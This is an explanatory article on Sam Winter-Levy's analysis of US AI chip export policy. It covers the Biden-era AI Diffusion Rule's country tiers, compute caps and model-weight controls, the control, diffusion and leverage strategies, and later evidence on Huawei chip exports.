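# Sam Winter-Levy on US AI Chip Exports and the AI Diffusion Rule

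## What did the AI Diffusion Rule require, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Sam Winter-Levy is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, where he works on emerging technology and national security. Between December 2024 and May 2025, he published three pieces on which countries should be able to buy advanced American AI chips, how many, and on what conditions. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), published on December 13, sorts the competing views into three strategies. *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (Winter-Levy, 2025), published on January 13, explains the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration released that day. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), published on May 8, sets out what should come after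 the rule.

The AI Diffusion Rule, officially the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion," limited how much AI computing power companies could ship to most countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued the rule a week before President Biden left office, and the Trump administration never enforced it.

### Why chips

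The rule controlled both chips and model weights because of how developers make AI models. A model is a program that runs its input through a long series of mathematical operations, and its weights are the numbers that determine how much each operation counts. Before training, the model's output is meaningless. During training, developers feed it data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips and several months or more. People in the field call this computing power "compute". Because chips differ in speed, they often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used data-center chip.

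The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) bases its case on the fact that a model's design is often public, or at least easier to copy than the weights are to reproduce. A hostile government that has the design still needs either the finished weights or enough chips to train its own. Weights are hard to guard because a thief who obtains them can instantly copy them anywhere, whereas chips are physical goods that a seller has to ship. The argument also depends on more compute producing a more capable model, and BIS called compute only a "reasonable proxy" for performance, to be replaced if a better measure appeared.

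The rule relied on export licenses, which are government permissions to send a controlled product to a particular buyer. BIS reviews each application under a stated policy, such as a presumption of approval or a presumption of denial. US law also covers many chips made abroad with American technology.

### From the 2023 controls to a worldwide rule

In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for sending advanced chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. A year later it extended the chip controls to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and states in Central Asia. It also required licenses for sales anywhere in the world to buyers headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, so that a Chinese company could not avoid the controls by ordering through a foreign branch.

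Winter-Levy traces the AI Diffusion Rule to that 2023 expansion. US officials worried that Chinese institutions could use chips without importing them, by renting access to data centers abroad over the internet. They also worried that Chinese buyers would set up shell companies in countries that could still import chips, and that smugglers would divert legal shipments to barred buyers. The Gulf states were a difficult case because they had money, energy and large AI ambitions, but also close ties to China.

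The case of G42, the UAE's leading technology company, shows how licensing worked in practice. To get Nvidia chips, G42 agreed after months of negotiation to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove equipment made by China's Huawei and partner with Microsoft, and the US government granted the licenses in return. Microsoft and the Biden administration both considered this a success because it drew an important Gulf company away from Chinese suppliers and let an American company monitor its AI work. But the wait frustrated nearly everyone involved, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy add that officials never reached the broader agreement they wanted with the UAE government. The US government could not repeat this process for every large data center in every country.

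Smugglers could also evade country-by-country controls by moving to countries the controls didn't cover. After the 2023 restrictions on the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected that if Washington tightened controls there too, it would move again, perhaps to India or Latin America. A worldwide license requirement would leave smugglers no uncontrolled country to move to, but BIS would have too many applications to process unless most trade could go ahead without individual review.

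Officials therefore wanted bulk approval for trusted buyers. As a first step, BIS opened its Validated End User program to data centers in October 2024. Companies that met security conditions could win approval in advance and then receive chips without a license for each shipment. Caps on what each country could buy were still under discussion that winter, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024) paper. The January rule combined advance approval with country caps. It was meant to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and allied countries while letting American companies continue selling nearly everywhere else. Winter-Levy judged much of the rule's conceptual basis sound.

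### Three tiers of countries

The rule required a license to send advanced chips to any destination, then exempted or restricted buyers based on their location. Its three groups are commonly called "tier one", "tier two" and "tier three".

Tier one consisted of eighteen allies and partners: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Finland, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could buy as many chips as they liked for use there, but they had to certify that they would not pass the chips on to companies from outside the group, or rent those companies enough computing power to train one of the models the rule controlled. The exemption depended on a company's headquarters as well as its location, so a data center in France with an Emirati parent company did not qualify.

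Tier three covered places under an arms embargo, which the law firm Perkins Coie lists as Macau and twenty-two countries, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They already faced a near-total ban on advanced chips, and the rule kept that ban.

All other countries, which made up most of the world, were in tier two. They included India, Israel, Switzerland, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and nineteen of NATO's thirty-two members, among them Poland and Portugal.

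### How many chips a tier-two country could buy

BIS set its limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing speed. A faster chip used up more of an allowance, so buyers could not get around a limit by ordering fewer but more powerful chips. The chip counts in most accounts come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet released with the rule. These counts match the legal text. Dividing 790 million TPP by 50,000 chips gives 15,800 TPP per chip, about the TPP of one H100, and dividing the other TPP limits by 15,800 gives the other chip counts.

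| Limit for tier two | In TPP | In H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a license, per company per year | 26.9 million | about 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 through 2027 | 790 million | about 50,000 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | up to about 100,000 |
| Approved local company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Approved local company, per country, 2027 | 5,064 million | about 320,000 |

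A university or hospital would normally have stayed within the first limit. It would have needed no license, only a certificate that it had not exceeded the year's allowance, and its chips would not have counted toward the national cap. The White House said the overwhelming majority of orders fell into this category.

Chips sold to larger buyers without approved status counted against their country's cap. BIS would presume approval of license applications until licensed shipments since the start of 2025 reached the cap, and then refuse further applications. The 50,000 cap covered all three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have nothing left for 2026 or 2027. A government could have its cap raised, to as much as double, by giving Washington assurances about protecting the technology.

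Companies approved as National Validated End Users received by far the largest allowance. Any company based outside tier three could apply, and Winter-Levy gives G42 as an example. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the allowance to grow every quarter through 2026, keeping it about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. Each company received a separate allowance in each country where it held approval, and BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) confirms that these chips did not count against the country cap. A tier-two country could therefore have had more than 50,000 chips. Three approved companies in the UAE, for example, could together have owned 960,000 H100-equivalents there by 2027 without using any of the country's own 50,000.

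AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the operative provisions, lists in full the heavy conditions an approved company had to meet. The company had to meet the US government's strictest security standard for unclassified cloud systems. It had to end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from tier-three manufacturers, much as G42 had done with Huawei, and avoid uses that enable human rights abuses, such as unlawful surveillance. It also had to report on its chips to BIS twice a year. National applicants also had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

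### Conditions for the large cloud companies

Companies based in the United States or another tier-one country could seek a broader status, Universal Validated End User. The category suited cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which own data centers on several continents and rent out the computing power. One approval would let them build in any country outside tier three, although BIS wanted 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site. In return they accepted limits on where they put their compute:

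- no more than 25 percent of it outside tier one;
- no more than 7 percent in any single tier-two country;
- for companies based in the United States, no more than 50 percent outside the United States.

Winter-Levy's January commentary presents the last condition as applying to every company with this status. In the legal text it binds only American ones.

An American company that owned one million H100-equivalents, including those of its parent and subsidiaries, would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place up to 250,000 in tier-two countries, but no more than 70,000 in any one of them, so it would have to build in at least four to use the full 250,000. The remaining 250,000 could go to allies such as Japan or Norway, or stay in the United States. A French company of the same size would face the same tier-two limits but would not have to keep any chips in the United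 States.

The 70,000 could exceed the 50,000 cap for a whole tier-two country because chips belonging to universal approved companies did not count toward national caps either. Since the company limits were percentages, they rose with the number of chips a company owned. A company would have to own about 1.43 million H100-equivalents in total to place 100,000 in one tier-two country.

The 50 percent floor may have changed less for companies than it appears to, since Winter-Levy points out that most of the world's AI compute was already in the United States. He expected it to affect future construction, with fewer very large clusters in tier-two countries and more data centers in the United States.

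### Model weights

Limiting chip exports does little good if someone can copy the finished model. The rule therefore put model weights under US export control for the first time, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) notes. The control covered closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Winter-Levy wrote in January 2025 that no existing model met the threshold.

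BIS would review any request to send a controlled model's weights to a company based outside tier one under a presumption of denial. Companies based in tier one could store the weights in tier-two countries without a license if the facility met the security standards, but they needed permission to train a controlled model there. The control also covered models that foreign developers trained abroad on chips subject to US export law.

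Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, were exempt. BIS reasoned that small companies and independent safety researchers depend on them, and that for now these benefits outweighed the risks. It also judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones. A developer could train an open model further and keep the exemption if the extra training was modest.

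The exemption also affected closed models. BIS saw no point in controlling a closed model weaker than one that anybody could download, so the threshold rose as open models improved. If a developer published a model whose performance would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, closed models trained with less than that would no longer be controlled, even if they exceeded the original threshold.

People in tier-two countries could still use American AI under the rule. A company in Brazil or India, for example, could query the most advanced closed models over the internet. The rule restricted where model weights and the largest computing clusters could be located, and who could own them.

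The rule took legal effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, two days later. The compliance date was May 15, 2025, for nearly everything except the most demanding security standards, which companies had until January 15, 2026, to meet.

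## What are the three export strategies in "The AI Export Dilemma"?

*The AI Export Dilemma* came out a month before the AI Diffusion Rule. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had promised a "new global approach to AI diffusion" in the administration's final months. In the paper, Winter-Levy asked how widely the United States should share its AI technologies. Over three months, he conducted dozens of interviews with companies, academics and policymakers from across American politics, and with foreign officials and analysts in cities including Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh.

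Winter-Levy wanted to describe the debate for the incoming Trump administration, and he does not endorse any of the three strategies. Control would keep advanced AI within the United States and a few close allies. Diffusion would spread American AI abroad quickly, with few restrictions. Leverage would trade access for concessions. Despite its name, the AI Diffusion Rule was not a strategy of diffusion, because it limited exports. Winter-Levy identifies most of his interviewees only as "industry sources" or "Emirati sources", so readers can't tell how many people hold each view.

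### Control

Under a strategy of control, only a small club of countries could get the most advanced technology. The club would include Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It would probably also include Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and perhaps some other advanced democracies. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE would not be members. The United States would restrict exports of chips, large computing clusters and model weights, and might also bar Americans from helping to develop these technologies in certain countries.

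Winter-Levy finds the clearest case for control in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner thinks AI could greatly speed up scientific and military progress, possibly within a few years. The chapter *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecasts many trillions of dollars of spending on chips, data centers and power by the end of the decade. If he is right, data centers are strategic assets. He objects to putting the next Manhattan Project in the hands of "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship".

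One danger is theft, because a host government's access to the building and its staff makes it easier to steal model weights, training data and research secrets. Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and took sensitive information, and infiltrating a company would be easier for them on Saudi soil. Chinese spies can also work more easily in the Gulf states than in the United States or its closest allies.

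The other danger is that local officials who believed a major breakthrough was imminent could seize the data center, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. A government that did this would keep the chips but probably lose its supply of new ones. Because chips go out of date quickly, seizure would be a bad choice unless the breakthrough really was close.

Advocates of control also worry about a race with more competitors. The United States and China already have reasons to cut corners on safety to stay ahead of each other. If American exports helped a third or fourth country reach the frontier, every developer would have less time for testing, and American companies and regulators would have less influence over how the technology developed. This assumes that the excluded countries couldn't reach the frontier without American chips. It also assumes American developers would use some of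 their lead for safety work, which the existing race with China makes less certain.

Finally, advocates of control think a temporary lead is worth having. They need to show only that a few years' advantage in a militarily useful technology would matter, not that the United States will dominate chipmaking forever.

Dubach's May 2026 scorecard, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds Aschenbrenner's essay more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Commercial deals and looser export controls went against the security response he had expected from governments. That counts against his prediction, but it doesn't settle whether governments should have responded as he expected.

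### Diffusion

Supporters of diffusion think that controls would fail and would hurt American companies. They include many technology companies and investors, and analysts who expect AI to change the world gradually. Dean Ball, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center, called export controls, particularly on AI models, "a losing recipe" for keeping American leadership. Supporters generally favor open-weight models and oppose new government powers over software, though some accept limited controls on chips.

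Winter-Levy reports two historical precedents. US controls on commercial satellites may have helped rival space industries grow and take market share from American companies. During the Industrial Revolution, Britain restricted exports of textile machinery, which mainly shrank the market for British manufacturers and eventually gave other countries a competitive edge. Chip controls would not necessarily do the same, because the harm to the exporter depends on whether someone else can make the product, and how soon. But the precedents show why lost sales could become a security problem, since the foreign revenue American companies lose could instead pay for a rival's factories and research.

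There is also an argument for exporting quickly, since the first seller in a market may keep it for years. A company that has built its software on one cloud provider's systems finds it expensive to switch, and some services become more useful as more people adopt them. According to industry sources, this early-seller advantage was one justification for Microsoft's partnership with G42.

China might not need the best chips to compete for these customers, because running a finished model (inference) can require fewer cutting-edge chips than training a new one. A country that could not get an American data center might prefer a local Chinese one to renting from a distant American cloud company, because the service could be better and the government would have more control over it.

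Supporters of diffusion also see political benefits. Ball argues that AI systems carry cultural and political values, so the country that exports them spreads its values too. Refusing to sell could also hurt diplomacy, since India and the UAE had tentatively joined international work on AI safety and might lose interest if Washington cut off their access to chips and models.

The most fundamental objection to control comes from the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. They study general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries eventually use. They argue that the effects of these technologies on the balance of power have been "broad, delayed, and shaped by indirect productivity spillovers". A country gains by getting its industries and workforce to use the technology, so a short head start on the invention matters much less.

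That is a good argument against sacrificing a lot for a short lead, but a weaker one for exports. If widespread use makes a country powerful, chips sold to Saudi Arabia may strengthen Saudi Arabia, while America's position depends on what American firms and schools do with AI at home. It is also in some tension with the argument for moving fast. Both could be true, since a company can lock in customers long before a new technology changes the balance of power, but accepting one gives no reason to accept the other.

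### Leverage

Advocates of leverage would let the government negotiate over exports, country by country. They disagree about what to ask for.

Lennart Heim, then at the think tank RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI want Washington to ask for better AI safety and security in exchange for chips. A country that wanted chips might have to report AI incidents, protect model weights from theft, make data centers check their customers' identities, or keep a registry of where its chips went. They would generally apply these conditions only to the very large computing resources that the most advanced models need. O'Keefe wants rules that are "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI".

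Others would ask for much more. Winter-Levy lists possible demands, including dropping Huawei, ending military exercises with China, voting with the United States at the UN, hosting American forces and adopting climate goals. He thought this version would suit Trump, who might offer chips to help secure an agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia.

Any such bargain requires Washington to judge what its technology is worth to the buyer, and it can get this wrong in two ways. Suppose a government would break with Huawei in return for 50,000 chips. If Washington asks only for larger purchases of American soybeans, an example that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy use, it gives away a strategic technology for very little. Now suppose the government wants the chips but wouldn't break with Huawei to get them. If Washington overestimates how scarce and valuable its chips are and insists on the break,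 it gets no deal, offends a possible partner and may lose the market to China. Asking for less reduces the risk of this second error but increases the risk of the first. Heim and O'Keefe's narrower demands are at least useful beyond the bargain, since better security makes the export itself less dangerous.

Negotiation also takes time, which can weaken the American position even if the eventual deal is good. Emirati sources told Winter-Levy that the Chinese government cited the delays in the G42 deal as proof that the United States was arrogant and unreliable.

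Another drawback of country-specific limits is that anyone could compare the numbers and see how much Washington trusted each state, which is why one industry source called them a "trustometer". When the AI Diffusion Rule came out soon afterward, Poland's deputy prime minister called the country's exclusion from the top tier "incomprehensible", and Israel convened an emergency panel, according to Egan (2025) in *Global Compute and National Security*, a report for the Center for a New American Security. Egan thinks the perceived loss of technical sovereignty may have done as much damage as any practical effect, even in countries with no plans for large computing clusters.

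### What the three camps disagree about

Winter-Levy presents timing as a key difference between supporters of control and supporters of diffusion. The three strategies, as he describes them, also involve different guesses about chips and buyers.

| | Control | Diffusion | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI becomes transformative | Perhaps within a few years, and suddenly | Gradually, over decades | Supporters differ |
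| How long the US chip lead lasts | Long enough to be worth protecting | Perhaps not long, so sell now | Long enough to bargain with, so bargain now |
| What countries do without US chips | Mostly go without, while China has few to spare | Buy from China or develop their own | Make concessions to get access |

Harithas (2025) argues in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, that how much diplomatic damage is worth accepting under the January rule depends on timing. Washington might reasonably alienate much of the world if it expected artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, within two or three years. But if it wanted long-term control of the world's AI infrastructure, the same policy could undermine that goal. Winter-Levy expected opinion to shift with the evidence, and thought a stark demonstration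 of a new AI capability would make control more appealing.

Supporters of all three strategies can accept that the United States leads in chips and that China may catch up. Supporters of control would use the time this lead provides to stay ahead, supporters of diffusion to win customers, and supporters of leverage to strike deals. So even an exact forecast of Chinese chip production wouldn't settle which strategy Washington should choose. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper that Winter-Levy co-wrote, the United States also had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, but this lead in data centers is fragile because of limits on power and permits at home and competition from China and the Gulf.

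US leverage depends most on foreign demand. The G42 deal suggests some buyers will make large concessions, but G42 is one company in a rich country with unusually large AI ambitions. Harithas thinks a group of middle-tier countries might instead build a less advanced AI system of their own. If it met most of their needs, they would have less reason to make concessions for the American one.

### Where the categories blur

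Winter-Levy calls the groupings "crude" and expects governments to combine them. A person can also favor different strategies for different products. For example, someone could reasonably support controls on chips but oppose them on software, because software is much easier to copy.

Later US policy has mixed the strategies in other ways. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the US promotes the spread of AI among allies and restricts supply to competitors, but a January 2026 rule opened some chip exports to China to case-by-case review. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a letter that required a license before any export of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Washington thus loosened a control on chips and imposed a very strict one on software, the opposite of the combination in Winter-Levy's example.

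Leverage also differs in kind from control and diffusion, which are answers to how much the United States should export. Leverage is a way of deciding who gets the exports and on what terms. Winter-Levy places it in the middle because bargaining would probably produce more exports than control and fewer than diffusion. Bargaining also draws on both of the other strategies, since it requires a believable threat to withhold chips and a real willingness to sell them. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy point out that a worldwide license requirement could serve either control or leverage. This depends on whether officials plan to refuse applications or to offer governments a way out of the requirement. Foreign governments might not know which to expect.

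### How the AI Diffusion Rule combined all three

In December, Winter-Levy thought the Biden administration was moving toward leverage. The rule that followed used all three strategies, and Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy later called it a compromise between them. The limits on the largest clusters and on model weights were control measures. The license-free allowance and the advance approvals for cloud companies served diffusion by letting most trade continue. The higher caps for governments that reached agreements with Washington and the large allowances for approved local companies provided leverage.

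However, the rule applied leverage differently from the G42 deal, which was negotiated privately. The rule published many of its terms in advance, so a company could see what it had to do and how many chips it could get. This could have reduced delay and made it harder for an official to give away chips for too little in return in a single deal. It also gave Washington less room to adjust its demands to each buyer, and the published tiers made the ranking of countries official.

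### Who has used the scheme

Writers outside Carnegie do not appear to have adopted or criticized the three-part scheme by name, so most of its visible uses are by Winter-Levy. In the Carnegie podcast episode *How Will AI Export Policies Redefine U.S. Global Influence?*, Besch and Winter-Levy (2025) discussed the rule and the rise of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The episode's notes list the December paper. They also list Aschenbrenner's essay and a book by Ding, which represent the two sides of the argument about timing. In May 2025 Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy used the scheme again, replacing "diffusion" with "promotion". Two months later *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) proposed a strategy for promoting American AI exports to the Global South.

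Other analysts cover similar ground with two categories, as in GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion*. Egan argues for a strategy to "protect and promote", keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies while supplying less powerful computing to partners. Egan thanks Winter-Levy, Heim and O'Keefe for comments on drafts. Unlike the December paper, Egan argues that Washington need not choose between leverage and selling widely, because the country that supplies the world's compute gains influence over the rules for its use.

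Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) challenges both control and leverage, though it does not mention the scheme. It faults both the Biden and Trump administrations for seeing chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with. It also argues that treating chips as a permanent chokepoint is outdated, partly because smuggling makes the controls hard to enforce. If that is right, control protects less than its supporters hope, and Washington has less to bargain with.

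## Would the rule have pushed partners toward Chinese suppliers?

Winter-Levy gave the AI Diffusion Rule qualified approval on the day it came out. He thought much of the concept was sound but found the text long and overcomplicated, full of exceptions added as government agencies argued over it. He thought the rule would work only if BIS handled licenses competently, sparing buyers the long waits that had frustrated everyone in the G42 negotiations, and if the United States reformed its energy and permitting rules. He saw little point in steering data centers to the country if companies couldn't get the power or permission to build them there.

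Those were his own judgments. In much of the rest of his commentary, he reports how others had reacted, including the companies that expected to lose business.

### The backfill objection

Nvidia and Oracle, which rents out computing power, lobbied intensely against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea." According to Winter-Levy, the companies argued that caps and paperwork would drive tier-two countries to China, the only other available supplier, and that Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent would then take most of the global AI market. US officials used the term "backfill" for Chinese suppliers filling orders that American controls prevented or delayed.

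Winter-Levy considered some of this opposition self-serving, since the rule limited what the companies could sell and where they could build. Oracle, for example, planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which Harithas calculated would probably break the 7 percent limit on a company's compute in any one tier-two country. But Winter-Levy also thought the backfill argument had strategic logic.

Backfill requires a buyer who would rather have Chinese chips than accept American conditions or go without, and a Chinese supplier with chips to spare. According to Winter-Levy, Biden officials had worried about backfill throughout the previous year but saw no evidence that China could export large numbers of AI chips in the near future. Chinese companies were still stockpiling chips, smuggling them and importing weaker Western ones. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers outside China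 with its own advanced AI chips. The officials argued that Washington could ask a lot in return for American chips as long as China could not meet its own demand. Winter-Levy added that this leverage might weaken once China could make advanced chips at scale.

Harithas criticized the rule but agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip could perform 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, compared with 2,250 trillion for Nvidia's best chip. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected that China would produce 1.8 million Ascend chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips, most of them faster than Ascend chips, in the United States alone. Of 263 AI models whose hardware was known, only two had used Ascend chips.

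The officials' reply is convincing about Chinese suppliers replacing US chips on a large scale, but less so about small deals. A Chinese supplier short of chips at home might still send a few thousand abroad to gain a foothold or please a friendly government.

In the short term, the rule might even have tied tier-two countries more closely to American companies. Harithas describes a local firm that has borrowed heavily to build a data center and is waiting for approval to import chips. Because its loan payments come due whether or not the chips arrive, the firm would probably lease the building to an American cloud company that already had approval. That would lock local customers in to the American company's systems and make a later switch to Huawei less likely.

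### Who supported the rule

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, praised the rule's approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. Anthropic sells access to AI models, so chip caps threatened its sales less directly than Nvidia's. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had "strongly encourage[d]" the administration to go ahead in a letter of January 2, eleven days before BIS released the rule, so it was backing the plan rather than the final text. Some Republicans attacked the rule, but Winter-Levy saw broad support among those who favored a hard line on China.

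In April 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, endorsed the rule's security aims in a submission titled *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion*. It warned that even a short pause in controls could let Chinese buyers stockpile and smuggle chips. CNAS wanted to keep something like the caps for countries that might overtake the United States in AI, naming Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and to make small purchases easy for everyone. It also acknowledged that the rule's complexity had caused "substantial concern among international partners" and recommended doing more to promote American AI abroad.

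### Resentment without a Chinese alternative

A government can resent the rule and still buy American chips because it has no good alternative. The diplomatic damage therefore matters even if Chinese suppliers never fill the gap.

Most NATO members were in tier two, and only ten of the European Union's twenty-seven members were in tier one. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had strongly supported American security policy after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and Harithas expected them to feel slighted, "and bitterly so." He suspected that Washington had judged countries partly on how strictly they enforced export controls, and that it saw parts of Eastern Europe as a smuggling risk. Egan reports that Poland and Israel both objected quickly. Poland seems very unlikely to respond by buying Huawei chips, but it could become less willing to help with the next set of American controls.

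India had more at stake commercially. It had about 3 gigawatts of data center capacity planned, and its richest businessman, Mukesh Ambani, had announced a campus in Gujarat that would add about the same amount. Harithas ranked India second, after Malaysia, among the countries the rule would hurt most, though he thought its close ties to American cloud companies would reduce the harm. Winter-Levy called India a key partner and warned that other countries might see security conditions that Washington considered sensible as an attempt to impose American values.

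He also thought the rule would have little effect on most countries, because few had both the ambition and the ability to build major AI data centers. Harithas's figures support this. Only four tier-two countries had more than one gigawatt of capacity planned, compared with nine of the eighteen tier-one countries. Some tier-two buyers would have gained. Companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, which had needed a license for any advanced chip, could have bought small quantities without one.

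Harithas still rejects the argument that the rule mattered little because it affected few countries. He writes that telling a country it was never going to win is different from telling it "you are not allowed to try." The affected countries were also important. Malaysia's data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3.5 gigawatts in 2027. But Harithas expected ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity, so part of Malaysia's boom was the kind of remote Chinese access that the rule was meant to prevent.

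Winter-Levy's reassurance was probably sounder for 2025 than for 2027, because more countries might have reached their caps over time. By Harithas's conversion, an allowance of 50,000 H100s would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or about 13,200 of the still newer GB300s. The total computing power would be the same, but it would be a shrinking share of what a leading developer used.

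Harithas worried most about gradual drift. He expected tier-two governments to accept the rule in public, use up their allowances and quietly look for ways to depend less on Washington. To prevent this, he proposed a "Tier 2A" with higher caps and faster approvals for countries that had invested heavily in data centers and agreed to stricter enforcement.

### What Huawei has sold abroad

The US government never enforced the rule, so there is no direct test of whether it would have pushed partners toward Chinese suppliers. Events since then took place without the country caps, which makes them better evidence about supply than about demand. If Huawei had few chips to export in 2026, it would probably have had few under the rule too. But a country that chose Nvidia without a cap might have turned to a Chinese supplier after reaching one.

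So far the supply of Chinese AI chips for export has been very small. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that by August 2026 Huawei had spent more than a year trying to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 it had offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia only a couple of thousand chips of its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the better 910C.

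Huawei then offered Egypt 2,008 chips, including 1,408 from its new 950 series for training AI models. Stan estimates that the full order would roughly match the capability of a few hundred top Nvidia processors. If that means 400 GB300s, the order equals about 1,500 H100s by Harithas's conversion. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, a single company could have bought about 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license, so the rule would have given a buyer of that size little reason to turn to Huawei.

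The US State Department tried to assemble a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee (2026), in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington*, reports that Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data center using Nvidia technology soon after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September. Lee describes China's technology business in the Middle East as broad but shallow, with dozens of agreements in Saudi Arabia and the UAE since 2018 but much of the work in surveillance and smart cities. The Egyptian case supports the officials' view that American chips were the stronger offer. It also gives Nvidia's side some support, because Washington competed by quickly making an attractive offer, which caps or slow approvals could have made harder.

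Malaysia is a better example for those who worry about backfill. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government was leaning toward Huawei's 910C for a $494 million national AI project, though nobody had signed a contract. If the deal went through, Malaysia would be the first foreign government to openly choose Chinese AI chips over American ones. But it was considering Huawei with no cap in force. The project was meant to give Malaysia more control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a reprint of the Bloomberg story. A government with that aim might want a non-American supplier even if it could buy unlimited American chips.

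Other US policies also held Huawei back. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment limited how many chips it could produce, and in 2025 the Trump administration warned that using the 910C anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. Huawei's poor export record therefore doesn't show that buyers had no interest in its chips.

### Chinese demand and rented computing power

China's own AI companies were still absorbing large numbers of chips in 2026. The developer DeepSeek reportedly planned to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). That project would use about eighty times as many chips as Huawei offered Egypt. Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). US controls restrict Nvidia's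 sales there, so Huawei's lead at home is weak evidence of how it would do in an open market.

Huawei was still looking for customers abroad. The head of its Latin American cloud business said it was considering deploying Ascend chips in the region (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, was due in 2027, though The Straits Times (2026) reports in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* that the company still trailed Nvidia's top products.

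Chinese companies can also sell computing power without exporting chips. In November 2026 Huawei and several partners opened a $150 million cluster of 950DT chips for foreign customers in a southern Chinese coastal city, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). On November 30 Huawei Cloud began offering its Ascend 950 service to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026).

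The Biden officials' argument, as Winter-Levy reports it, covered chip exports and data centers abroad, but not the possibility that a company in a country that had reached its cap could rent computing power located in China. The chip shortage still limits how much computing power China can rent out, because chips serving foreign customers are unavailable to Chinese ones. Renting also does little for a government like Malaysia's that wants control over its own data.

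### How long the shortage might last

*Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group in December 2026, forecasts how many times more compute the United States will have than Chinese firms can use, under each of two US policies. In one, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American compute through large US cloud companies. In the other, it strictly enforces controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China.

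| US policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

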